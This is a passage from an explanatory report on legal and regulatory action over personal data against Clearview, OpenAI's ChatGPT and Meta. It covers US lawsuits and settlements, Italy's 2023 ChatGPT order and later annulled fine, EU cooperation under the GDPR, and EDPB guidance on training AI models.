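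This difference follows from the wording of the two laws. The timing depended more on discretion. Any affected user in Illinois could start a case, and several did in 2015. Texans had to wait for one official to act, and he did so only after the Illinois settlement had shown what such a case could be worth. That settlement may well have raised the Texas one, so the two results are not independent. The maximum penalties also differed, and Meta was a larger company by 2024. Two settlements are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

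### Vermont's two lawsuits

Vermont had no comparable biometric law, but its attorney general was among the first public officials to sue Clearview. He sued in March 2020 under the state's consumer protection act and a new law on data brokers, and asked the court to make Clearview immediately stop collecting Vermonters' photographs (Vermont Attorney General's Office, 2020). MediaPost's *Vermont Can Proceed With Lawsuit Against Clearview Over Facial Recognition* reports that a judge let most of the case proceed that year but dismissed the claim that Clearview had acquired data fraudulently.

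The suit later failed because the state had filed it in the wrong county, VTDigger reports. A new attorney general, Charity Clark, filed again in the state capital in April 2025, this time under the consumer protection act alone. In December 2025, Judge Daniel Richardson of the Vermont Superior Court dismissed that case as well, holding in *State of Vermont v. Clearview AI, Inc* that the court had no jurisdiction over the company.

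Under the US Constitution, a state court can hear a case like this one against an outside company only if the company has deliberately directed its activities at the state. Vermont pointed to four links:

- Clearview held data about Vermont residents.
- One of its customers, the Department of Homeland Security, had an office in the state.
- It had once offered a free trial to a Vermont bank, which apparently did not become a customer.
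- It had registered as a data broker in Vermont in 2020.

Richardson found these insufficient, separately and together. The state relied mainly on the first, but he reasoned that only the company's own dealings with Vermont count, and Clearview had copied the pictures from the internet without targeting the state or its residents. He contrasted Clearview with Meta, which Vermont could sue over Instagram because tens of thousands of Vermont teenagers used the app under contracts with the company, and because Meta sold advertising aimed at them.

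The reasoning has the odd result that a company that deals with Vermonters can be sued in Vermont, while one that collects their pictures without ever contacting them may not be. Clark raised this objection after the ruling, saying, "We aren't the purchaser; we are the purchased." She said her office was considering its options and called on the legislature to act.

The Canadian offices had rejected a similar defence, partly because Clearview had copied Canadians' images, and the European authorities also relied on the presence in the EU of the people whose data Clearview used. The legal tests only partly explain the different results. Clearview had also had users in Canada, whereas it had no customers in Vermont, which made the state's case weaker. Vermont's attorney general had the power to sue and used it twice, but after almost six years no court had ruled on whether Clearview had treated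 Vermonters unfairly.

### A nationwide settlement paid in shares

Meanwhile, private lawyers were trying to reach a settlement covering the whole country. A federal judicial panel had sent eleven lawsuits against Clearview to one court in Illinois, where the plaintiffs wanted to represent everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. They relied on the Illinois act, on privacy and publicity laws in California, New York and Virginia, and, for everyone else, on unjust enrichment, the principle that a company should give up profits it made unfairly at another's expense.

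Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the two sides agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake if the company was sold or went public. A retired judge, appointed by the court as settlement master, could instead sell the class's rights or, until the end of September 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. Claimants from Illinois would each get ten shares of the proceeds, those from California, New York or Virginia five, and all others one.

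At Clearview's estimated value of $225 million in January 2024, the stake was worth $51.75 million. The lawyers were to receive 39.1%, leaving about $31.5 million. The settlement's administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims, so the average payment would have been roughly $250 to $485, before other costs. This is similar to the Facebook payments in Illinois, but only because so few people were expected to claim, and it assumes that someone would eventually buy the stake at that price.

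Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, led by Vermont, opposed the settlement. According to Biometric Update's *AGs from 22 states and DC oppose Clearview's biometric data privacy settlement* and the court's opinion, they objected mainly that it would not stop Clearview from using people's faces, that the money was speculative and might never arrive, and that the lawyers' share was too high.

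Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025 and answered the objections in a long opinion that May. On the first, she held that a court should compare a settlement with what the plaintiffs could have won at trial. Only the Illinois act dealt directly with biometric data, and it did not clearly apply outside Illinois. The ACLU had also already obtained most of what an injunction under that act could provide. On the second, she reasoned that if the class refused the uncertain stake, the realistic alternative was a claim against a bankrupt company whose secured lenders would be paid first. On the lawyers' fees, she noted that courts in the region had routinely approved 30% or more.

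She also said that the attorneys general had not identified any law that Clearview was breaking and did not want to bar the police from using its database. She thought further protection was a job for legislatures. By then, Clearview had extended its opt-out from Illinois to eleven other states in response to their new privacy laws. This is good evidence that the wording of state laws affects what Clearview does even without a judgment against the company, though an opt-out is a much smaller concession than deletion.

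Two class members from outside the four favoured states appealed. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reported that attorneys general from 24 states and the District of Columbia supported them, and this time suggested that a settlement without an injunction should at least let everyone in the country opt out. California and New York joined this brief, but Illinois and Virginia did not. The size of their residents' shares cannot fully explain this split, because Californians, New Yorkers and Virginians were all to receive the same.

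The appeals court set the approval aside on 13 July 2026 in *In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026) because nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would receive one share each. Everyone who had approved the deal for the class came from one of the four states with larger shares. The ten-to-one ratio might be fair, given how much stronger the Illinois claims were, but the court had no way to tell. It did not consider the missing injunction or the payment in equity a problem in itself.

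The attorneys general thus got the result they wanted without persuading the court on their main points. Hamilton also said that rules on unjust enrichment differ so much between states that a suitable nationwide injunction would be "just about impossible". The case went back to the lower court, where any new settlement will need someone to represent the residents of the other 46 states. A separate suit in California may reach a jury sooner, in a trial set for 1 March 2027, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

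## 2023: Italy blocks ChatGPT and other EU authorities do not

In the spring of 2023, OpenAI, like Clearview, had no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority, so every EU data protection authority could have acted against ChatGPT on its own territory. Several opened investigations, but only the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop using people's data while it investigated. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks.

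### The data breach and the emergency order

On 20 March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. It warned 440 people in Italy that the bug might have affected them, according to the Italian authority's later decision on the case, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

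OpenAI reported the breach to Ireland's authority on 23 March, but not to the Garante. The company was setting up an Irish subsidiary at the time, and later said it had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would share the report. The Garante opened its case because of press coverage.

On 30 March, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy until it had finished investigating. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four grounds:

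- OpenAI did not tell users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data.
- OpenAI did not check ages, although its terms excluded children under 13, who could therefore receive unsuitable answers.

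All four grounds concerned how ChatGPT had worked since its launch in November 2022, not the breach that prompted the case. The order covered adults as well as children, partly because OpenAI had no way to tell them apart.

The Garante restricted the use of data but did not ban the chatbot itself. Because a chatbot can hardly run without processing what its users type, OpenAI blocked access from Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). The block did not remove Italians' data from the models, which kept running elsewhere.

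### Nine conditions for ChatGPT's return

On 3 April, OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and it spoke to the regulator's board by video two days later. On 11 April, the board agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met seven conditions by the end of the month, and set two more with later deadlines. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out all nine. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and it restored access that day.

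| What the Garante required | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| A notice explaining to users and non-users how it trains models on their data | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and help page that cover training |
| A way for people in Italy to object to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Added a form for objections and deletion requests from people in Europe, and an email address |
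| A way to correct false personal data, or delete it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests through the same form or by email, and said it was still researching correction |
| A link to the notice that people can read before they register | 30 April | Put links on the home, login and registration pages, and showed them to existing users |
| Consent or legitimate interest, not contract, as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
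| A way for users to object to training on their conversations | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| An age gate that excludes minors on the basis of the age they state | 30 April | Refused accounts to under-13s and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| A plan for verifying ages | 31 May, in operation by 30 September | Proposed several methods in May and chose an outside company, Yoti, in September |
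| An information campaign in the Italian media, agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper advertisements and an interview without the Garante's agreement |

Some of these changes fell short of the conditions. The age gate let in teenagers who said a parent had agreed, and OpenAI could not promise to correct what its models generated about a person. The Garante still acknowledged OpenAI's "steps forward" and allowed the service to return while its investigation continued.

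The Garante also left open the hardest legal question, whether OpenAI could rely on legitimate interest instead of consent. Under the GDPR, a company that relies on legitimate interest must show that it needs the data and that its interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned. The Garante let OpenAI choose this basis but reserved the right to examine the choice later, according to its press release *ChatGPT* (2023).

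The two later conditions caused more friction. The Garante strongly objected to the media campaign because OpenAI had not agreed on it with the regulator in advance. OpenAI then proposed radio and television messages, but in June the Garante called the planned publicity below expectations and refused to let the campaign use its logo.

OpenAI pointed out that European authorities had no common position on age checks, and the Garante replied that choosing a method was the company's responsibility. OpenAI adopted a system in which Yoti could estimate a user's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years, or check an identity document or credit card. Yoti passed only the result to OpenAI. The company introduced this system only for users in Italy, while people across Europe could use the new objection form.

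### The other authorities' responses

The Garante based its competence on Article 55 of the GDPR because OpenAI had no lead authority. Every other authority could have acted on the same basis until February 2024, when the Irish authority became OpenAI's lead authority.

In early April, Spain's authority, the AEPD, asked the EDPB to make ChatGPT a priority (Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro, *Spain initiates pre-investigative proceedings against OpenAI, owner of ChatGPT*, 2023). A spokesperson said the aim was "harmonised actions" under the GDPR (IAPP, *AEPD urges EDPB probe into ChatGPT*). On 13 April, the AEPD opened its own preliminary investigation but did not restrict the service. It said it supported innovative technology that fully respected the law (Telecinco, *España inicia una investigación a OpenAI, propietaria de ChatGPT*, 2023).

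France's CNIL, which had fined Clearview six months earlier, was more cautious with OpenAI. On the same day as the Spanish announcement, it said it was reviewing five complaints, including one from a member of parliament, Eric Bothorel. *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* (Blocman, 2023) reports that France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, opposed blocking ChatGPT and preferred to regulate innovation so that it conformed to French principles. The CNIL is independent of the minister, but it did not block ChatGPT either.

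In Germany, the authorities of the 16 states supervise most private companies. The federal commissioner said that Germany could follow Italy's example, according to Reuters' *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force* (2023), but the states would have had to decide that. Hesse's authority shared Italy's concerns, warned against hasty assessments and asked OpenAI for much the same information as the Garante did, according to Clyde & Co's *ChatGPT faces further investigation from the EU and Beyond* (2023). One concern was that people's questions to ChatGPT can reveal their political or religious interests, or details of their family and sex lives.

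Poland's authority investigated ChatGPT after Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, complained that it had invented biographical details. The Garante had raised the same accuracy problem, but for everyone in Italy rather than one person.

On 20 April, Ireland's commissioner, Helen Dixon, said regulators had to work out how to regulate chatbots properly before rushing into prohibitions that "really aren't going to stand up" (Reuters' *Irish data regulator warns against rushing into chatbot bans* (2023)). Her office was still trying to understand the models and where their training data came from. But it had sent OpenAI questions about the March breach a week earlier, and it asked the Garante for more information on its findings, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

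Dixon's office delayed the EU launch of Google's Bard because Google had not provided a data protection impact assessment and other documents. The office was the lead authority because Google had its main establishment in Ireland. Bard had not yet launched in the EU, so the office could ask for evidence without taking the product away from existing users.

Other European authorities also investigated ChatGPT, but by March 2026 none had published a final decision on its launch period, from November 2022 to March 2023, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Its contributor recalls that soon after Italy fined OpenAI in late 2024, a representative of another authority said that authority's decision was ready and should appear very soon, but it never appeared. Digital Policy Alert's *Spanish Data Protection Authority investigation into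 OpenAI ChatGPT's data processing practices* still lists the Spanish case as under deliberation.

Discretion explains why the authorities responded differently in spring 2023. They were applying the same articles, and no court or lead authority restricted them. They disagreed mainly over whether a regulator should interrupt a popular service before finishing its investigation, and much less over what might be wrong with ChatGPT. Discretion explains the missing decisions less completely, because some authorities may have stopped work on their cases once Ireland became the lead authority.

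### A taskforce without binding powers

The Garante briefed the other authorities at an EDPB meeting on 13 April. The members created a taskforce to exchange information and encourage cooperation on possible enforcement against OpenAI, according to the minutes (EDPB, *78th Plenary meeting*, 2023). Authorities could choose whether to join.

At the same meeting, the board settled a dispute over a draft decision by Ireland, Meta's lead authority, on Meta's transfers of Facebook users' data. The board's decision gave the Irish authority binding instructions. There was no such draft in OpenAI's case. Each authority was freer to act against OpenAI than against Meta, but the board had fewer ways to make them agree.

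The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) lists three tasks that the board specified for the taskforce in January 2024: to exchange information about dealings with OpenAI and enforcement against it, to help coordinate public statements, and to identify quickly the issues that needed a common approach. The taskforce could not decide a case or tell an authority how to decide one.

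It did write a common questionnaire, which several authorities sent to OpenAI. The questionnaire covered the legal basis for using data, what OpenAI told people, security, how long it kept data and how people could exercise their rights, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. This gave the authorities comparable evidence, somewhat as Canada's joint investigations do, but they did not write joint findings on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

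The taskforce published its report on 23 May 2024, more than a year after the Italian order. It called its conclusions preliminary, and the EDPB said they did not prejudge any authority's investigation. Reuters reported that the findings represented a "common denominator" among the authorities. That wording suggests that the report contains only the conclusions they could all accept, and some authorities may have drawn further ones.

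The taskforce's views on scraping, the automated copying of web pages, are the most detailed. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* explains that the taskforce separated collecting training data, preparing it and training on it from the later use of people's prompts and ChatGPT's answers. A company relying on legitimate interest has to show at each stage that its interest outweighs the effect on people.

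Safeguards can tip that balance in the company's favour. The taskforce suggested defining precisely what to collect, leaving out certain categories of data and certain sources, such as public social media profiles, and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. It accepted that a company cannot examine every item in a huge dataset, but said OpenAI had to prove its safeguards worked. It did not decide whether OpenAI had done so, which left open whether the scraping was lawful.

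The taskforce was firmer on accuracy. A language model generates probable text and can invent facts about a person, which users are likely to believe. The taskforce thought OpenAI should warn users about this, but said such warnings were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). This supports one of the Garante's four grounds and means that the changes OpenAI had made to return to Italy had not solved the problem.

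The taskforce also said OpenAI could not use its terms of use to make users responsible for personal data they typed into ChatGPT. It noted that OpenAI steered people towards deleting false data because correcting it was technically difficult. It wanted the company to improve the ways people can exercise their rights.

### Did Italy overreach?

The criticism of the Garante is most convincing on procedure. Its president signed the order alone, under an internal rule for cases too urgent to wait for the four-member board. Carlo Blengino, writing on the Nexa mailing list three days later, objected that the order gave no reasons for the extraordinary urgency. OpenAI had already fixed the bug, and the four problems listed in the order had existed for months. The board ratified the order on 8 April but did not explain the urgency either.

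The Garante could also have taken a milder step in March by using its GDPR power to order OpenAI to comply with the law by a deadline, without first stopping the service for everyone in Italy. It used that power in April to impose its conditions. OpenAI might have made the same changes if the Garante had started with such an order, though probably not in four weeks.

The Garante's substantive complaints have held up better. At the time of the order, OpenAI's privacy policy existed only in English, was hard to find before registration and had no information for non-users about the use of their data for training. The Cross-Border Data Forum's contributor questioned whether the later fine was proportionate but considered the underlying breaches difficult to contest. In *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno*, Razzante (2023) defended the order as timely.

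Italy's share of the credit for OpenAI's changes is less certain. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the Garante's order with the privacy notice, the training opt-out and the age checks. It links the other authorities' investigations and the taskforce to broader steps, such as OpenAI opening a European office. This probably gives the order slightly too much credit. OpenAI later told the Garante that it had started documenting its legal basis in January 2023, and it had updated its privacy policy on 14 March, before the breach. But the age gate and the European objection form came after the Italian order. The Garante also set its conditions two days before Spain and France announced their inquiries and the EDPB created its taskforce, so Italy was probably the main cause of the April changes.

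Italy's Garante therefore overreached in how it started the case, but it was the only authority that quickly won concessions for users. People in the rest of Europe received much of the benefit, though only the Garante took the legal risk, and a Rome court annulled its later fine in March 2026. Dixon's prediction about bans remains untested, because OpenAI negotiated an end to the 2023 order and the fine was a separate decision.

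The approach also depends on the company wanting to return to Italy. In January 2025, the Garante blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek (Chiara, 2025). Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek did not engage with the GDPR's requirements, and the Italian ban was still in place in March 2026.

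## 2024 to 2026: Ireland becomes OpenAI's lead authority and Italy's fine is annulled

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) became OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024, when it recognised the company's Dublin subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment in the EU. Italy's Garante was still working on the case it had opened the previous spring, and it fined OpenAI €15 million that November. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the fine because the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, as the trade publication PPC Land (2026) stressed when the full reasons came out in May.

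### The one-stop-shop, step by step

The one-stop-shop applies when a company has an establishment in the EU and its use of personal data is cross-border. That means the data use involves establishments in several member states, or substantially affects people in more than one. The authorities then follow these steps:

| Step | GDPR article | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The authority in the country of the company's main or single establishment takes the lead | 56 | None |
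| The lead investigates and sends the other authorities concerned a draft decision | 60(3) | "Without delay" |
| The others may object | 60(4) | Four weeks |
| If the lead accepts an objection, it sends a revised draft, to which the others may object again | 60(5) | Two weeks |
| If the lead rejects an objection, it refers the dispute to the EDPB, which adopts a binding decision by a two-thirds majority | 65(2) | One month, or two in complex cases |
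| If the EDPB cannot reach two-thirds, it decides by simple majority | 65(3) | Two more weeks |
| The lead adopts a final decision that follows the EDPB's | 65(6) | One month |

An objection has to be "relevant and reasoned". It must dispute whether the company broke the GDPR, or whether the lead authority's proposed measures are lawful, and it must explain the risk the draft poses to people's rights. If nobody objects in time, the draft binds all the authorities concerned.

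The fixed deadlines add up to about five months, but they only start with the first draft. The GDPR sets no deadline for that draft, so a lead authority can investigate for years before the others have anything to object to.

In a few situations, another authority can act without the lead authority. It can handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country, unless the lead claims it within three weeks. Under Article 66, it can also take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months and ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, which the board must adopt within two weeks.

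Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not an EU member, used both parts of Article 66 against Meta in 2023. In July it temporarily banned the company's behavioural advertising, and in October the EDPB instructed the Irish authority to impose a ban across the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

### Acquiring a lead authority during a case

The GDPR does not specify what happens to an open case when a company from outside the EU sets up an establishment there. The EDPB addressed this in Opinion 8/2019, at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. In the board's view, the company can use the one-stop-shop once it has the establishment, and any authority with a pending case transfers it to the new lead authority, which continues it in cooperation with the others.

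Once an authority has adopted a final decision, a later change of establishment no longer affects its competence. The board chose this cut-off because it is easy to identify and makes it less likely that two authorities, or none, will consider themselves in charge.

Registering a subsidiary under company law is not enough to create an establishment under the GDPR, which requires real activity through stable arrangements, as PPC Land points out. On 13 February 2024, two days before the DPC recognised OpenAI's subsidiary, the EDPB clarified the test for a main establishment in its Opinion 04/2024. A company's EU headquarters qualifies only if the company decides there why and how it uses personal data, and has the power there to carry out those decisions. A company that makes these decisions outside the EU has no main establishment and cannot use the one-stop-shop.

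OpenAI opened its Dublin office in 2023. It then changed its European terms of service and told users by email that the office would be responsible for their data, according to CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Shifts EU Data Privacy Responsibility to Dublin Office*. The Rome court later treated the subsidiary as OpenAI's single establishment and relied on the DPC's recognition, without examining which decisions the Dublin office made.

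### Italy's decision no. 755

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI registers its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante formally notifies OpenAI of the breaches it alleges |
| 15 February 2024 | The DPC recognises OpenAI Ireland and becomes the lead authority |
| 11 April 2024 | The Garante holds its final hearing |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante adopts decision no. 755 |
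| 20 December 2024 | The Garante announces the decision |
| 21 March 2025 | The Rome court suspends the fine and the information campaign |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the decision |
| 28 May 2026 | The court's full reasons become public |

The Garante found that OpenAI had committed five breaches:

- It had not reported the data breach of 20 March 2023 to the Garante.
- It had not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it started using personal data.
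- Its privacy policy did not give people enough information.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not carried out the media campaign that the Garante had required in April 2023.

Besides the fine, the Garante ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, using content the Garante had approved in advance. It had never used this power before, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, asked whether the decision would end the dispute, but the dispute continued.

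Because OpenAI now had a lead authority, the Garante divided the case. It kept the breaches that it considered finished before 15 February 2024 and sent the DPC those that were still continuing, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). ChatGPT's false statements about people were one of the four grounds for the 2023 order but are not among the five breaches, so the Garante probably referred that issue to the DPC.

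OpenAI asked the court to annul the fine and the campaign, or at least reduce the fine. Its appeal automatically suspended the campaign. The court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million, which it did in May 2025.

### Why the court annulled the decision

OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal. Judge Damiana Colla accepted the first, that the Garante was not competent, and did not examine the other nine. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its sanctions procedure in January 2024, but held that it should have transferred the case as soon as the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland the following month.

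The court relied mainly on Opinion 8/2019. It acknowledged that the opinion is not binding, but considered it an authoritative guide to a question that the GDPR leaves open. The opinion requires authorities to transfer pending cases, and the Garante's case was still pending in February 2024 because it did not adopt its final decision until November of that year.

The Garante argued that the opinion covers only continuing breaches, citing a paragraph in which the EDPB wrote that the questions before it "mainly" concern such breaches. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". It reasoned that the board had described the usual case without excluding others, because a continuing breach is more likely to overlap with a change of establishment.

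The court also saw a practical problem with dividing a case in this way. Lawyers often disagree about whether a breach has ended, so a judge would have to study the conduct in detail to find out which authority could deal with it. If a company had committed several breaches, different authorities might each handle part of the case. The court said this had happened here, since the Garante had sent some of the alleged breaches to Ireland and kept the rest.

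The Garante's other main argument was that the law in force at the time of a breach should decide which authority is competent. The court answered that the law had not changed, since the GDPR had applied throughout. The only new fact was that OpenAI had an Irish establishment. In support, the court cited other authorities that had investigated OpenAI and then sent their files to Dublin.

Finally, the court found that no exception allowed Italy's authority to act without the lead authority. ChatGPT also affected people outside Italy, the decision was not a provisional measure under the urgency procedure, and the DPC had not declined the case.

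The court made each side pay its own costs because the questions were new. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the outcome a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That fairly describes what the Garante lost, but the court did not rule that OpenAI's conduct was lawful.

The Garante removed decision no. 755 from its website after the judgment, "temporarily" according to its notice. In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court, but it is not publicly clear whether it did.

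### Who can now judge ChatGPT's launch

The most serious objection to the judgment comes from the legal scholars Christakis and Monga (2026), who argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country. OpenAI had no recognised establishment anywhere in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so Ireland had no special connection to what happened then.

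The unreported data breach is their best example. The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a breach, so OpenAI's deadline was around 23 March 2023, a day before it registered its Irish subsidiary. No authority can punish that failure if Italy has lost the power to do so and Ireland never had it.

They also worry about other companies, such as DeepSeek, which has no establishment in the EU and is under investigation by about a dozen European authorities. If DeepSeek set up an establishment there and obtained recognition a month before the first fine, every pending case would end at once under the Rome court's reasoning.

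This gap may not exist. Article 56 makes the lead competent for a company's cross-border processing and does not exclude processing from before the establishment opened. Opinion 8/2019 also assumes that the new lead can continue the cases it receives, which suggests that it can decide them. But no authority has tested this on a breach that ended before the company had an establishment in the EU, and the court gave the point little attention. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce had referred to transferring cases about "continuing or continuous" breaches, so the Garante's narrower reading had some support among its peers.

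The court's approach gives more certainty, since a single date is much easier to apply than a distinction between finished and continuing breaches. But a clear rule about competence is of little use to people whose case nobody can decide, so Christakis and Monga's objection fits the GDPR's purpose better. They suggest the EU's Court of Justice should settle the question. Until it does, a court in another member state could reasonably disagree with the Rome court.

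The Garante could have kept the case in Italy by issuing a final decision before OpenAI acquired a lead authority. It issued its formal allegations only 20 days before that date, ten months after the 2023 order. The court could still have annulled an earlier decision on one of the other nine grounds.

### What Ireland has done since

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had published no decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three new inquiries that it announced that year, into a children's hospital, TikTok and the social network X, but none into OpenAI. The DPC may still be assessing the files it received.

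The DPC has dealt with OpenAI less formally. Under what it calls supervision, it discusses new products with companies before they launch and recommends changes. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this as a voluntary model, separate from formal inquiries, that lets the DPC influence a product's design before the company starts using people's data. In its *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), an application for a regulators' prize, the DPC counted 97 recommendations to companies including OpenAI, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Meta. It did not specify how many went to OpenAI or what they were.

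The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), from December, gives a better idea of what this method can achieve. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read after users connected an email or messaging account. The DPC considered this unlawful, not least because the other people in a conversation would not know that an agent was reading it. According to the statement, the companies, which the DPC did not name, committed not to do it.

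Supervision works much better for future products than for past conduct, because a company can change a product before launch but can't give people in November 2022 the information they should have had then. The commitments are also hard for outsiders to check, and they produce no reasoned decision that other companies or courts could follow.

The DPC has been more forceful with X than with OpenAI. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that no lead authority had used such powers over AI before. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training data in April 2025. It announced another in 2026, after reports that people were using Grok to create sexualised images of real people, including children. The difference is partly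 because X's alleged breaches took place when Ireland was already its lead authority.

### Opinion 28/2024 on AI models

The authorities also needed a common view on whether companies could lawfully train AI models on personal data. In September 2024 the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on this, partly because of its discussions with Meta. The board adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December, after the Garante decided OpenAI's case but just before it announced the fine.

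The DPC first asked when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, in which case the GDPR no longer applies to the model itself. The EDPB answered that such a model is not always anonymous, although some developers argue that models contain only numerical weights and no information about anyone. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, and very unlikely that the model would reveal such data in answer to a query. Authorities have to consider all the means people are reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, and the developer has to document why its model is anonymous.

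The DPC also asked whether companies can rely on legitimate interest, the legal basis OpenAI chose in 2023, to develop and use models. The EDPB answered that they can if they pass the usual test of necessity and balance. The interest must be lawful, specific and real, such as building a chatbot or detecting fraud, and the balance depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB agreed with its ChatGPT taskforce that safeguards can help a company pass the balancing test. One of the EDPB's examples was an unconditional right to object before training begins.

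The last question was what happens to a model if its developer trained it unlawfully. If the same company then uses the model while it still contains personal data, the authority has to examine whether the original breach makes that use unlawful too. Another company that deploys the model should first check how the developer obtained the data. If the developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone uses it, the earlier breach does not affect its later use. Authorities can still punish the developer for the training, and the EDPB noted that they could order it to delete the dataset or even the model.

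These answers settled two disputes. After the opinion, an authority could hardly maintain that legitimate interest can never be a legal basis for training, and a company could hardly claim that all models are anonymous. But the EDPB left each authority to apply the opinion case by case. It did not assess any particular model or set a numerical threshold for the risk of extraction. It also did not address the rules on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, although almost any large collection of web pages contains such data.

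Two authorities could therefore read the same opinion and still disagree about the same model. The DPC wrote in its award application that the opinion had let it give companies clear and consistent advice across Europe. PPC Land, citing a March 2026 comparison of 19 sets of guidelines and regulatory actions, reports that the apparent consensus hides deep disagreement about the legal basis for training. Both accounts can be true because companies whose lead authority is in Dublin mostly hear Ireland's interpretation.

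### Meta trains on Europeans' posts

Meta's plan to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram was the first large test of the opinion. Meta's main establishment had been in Ireland for years, so the Irish regulator was clearly the lead authority.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) persuaded Meta to pause the plan in June 2024, and the pause lasted almost a year. Meanwhile, Meta improved its notices and made it easier to object. It also removed some identifying details from the data and added filters to stop the models from revealing personal information. *DPC statement on Meta AI* adds that Meta had to make its objection forms work inside its apps and across Europe, and to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working.

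Meta started training in late May 2025, and the DPC had not stopped it. According to *DPC Annual Report 2025*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the DPC had still not approved Meta's training or similar training by LinkedIn, or found that either complied with the GDPR.

The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction against Meta to prevent the training. Separately, Hamburg's data protection authority opened an urgency procedure under Article 66 that could have kept German users' data out of the training for three months.

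On 23 May 2025, the Cologne court refused the injunction. After a summary examination, it found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training its models and could not achieve the same result with less intrusive means. It gave weight to Meta's safeguards and to users' ability to object or make their posts private. It also noted that the DPC, as the responsible authority, had not acted to stop the training. Hamburg's authority dropped its procedure a few days later and said it preferred a common European approach.

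The results therefore converged, but the one-stop-shop did not guarantee this, because it binds data protection authorities and does not stop people or organisations from suing in national courts. The Cologne judges could have blocked the training in Germany while it continued in the rest of the EU. Their ruling was interim, so a court in full proceedings could still reach a different conclusion.

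Meta's users got stronger safeguards before training began, whereas the changes to ChatGPT came after OpenAI had trained its models and launched the service. The difference is partly due to the lead authority and partly due to timing, since Meta announced its plan in advance and the DPC could negotiate while the company still had something to gain by cooperating.

### Can companies choose their regulator?

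Critics of the one-stop-shop argue that it lets a company pick the most convenient authority. PPC Land describes how this might work after the Rome judgment. A company could launch a product across the EU without an establishment there and deal with any emergency orders. If fines began to look likely, it could open a subsidiary in a country whose authority is slow or lenient, and the other authorities would have to give up their cases.

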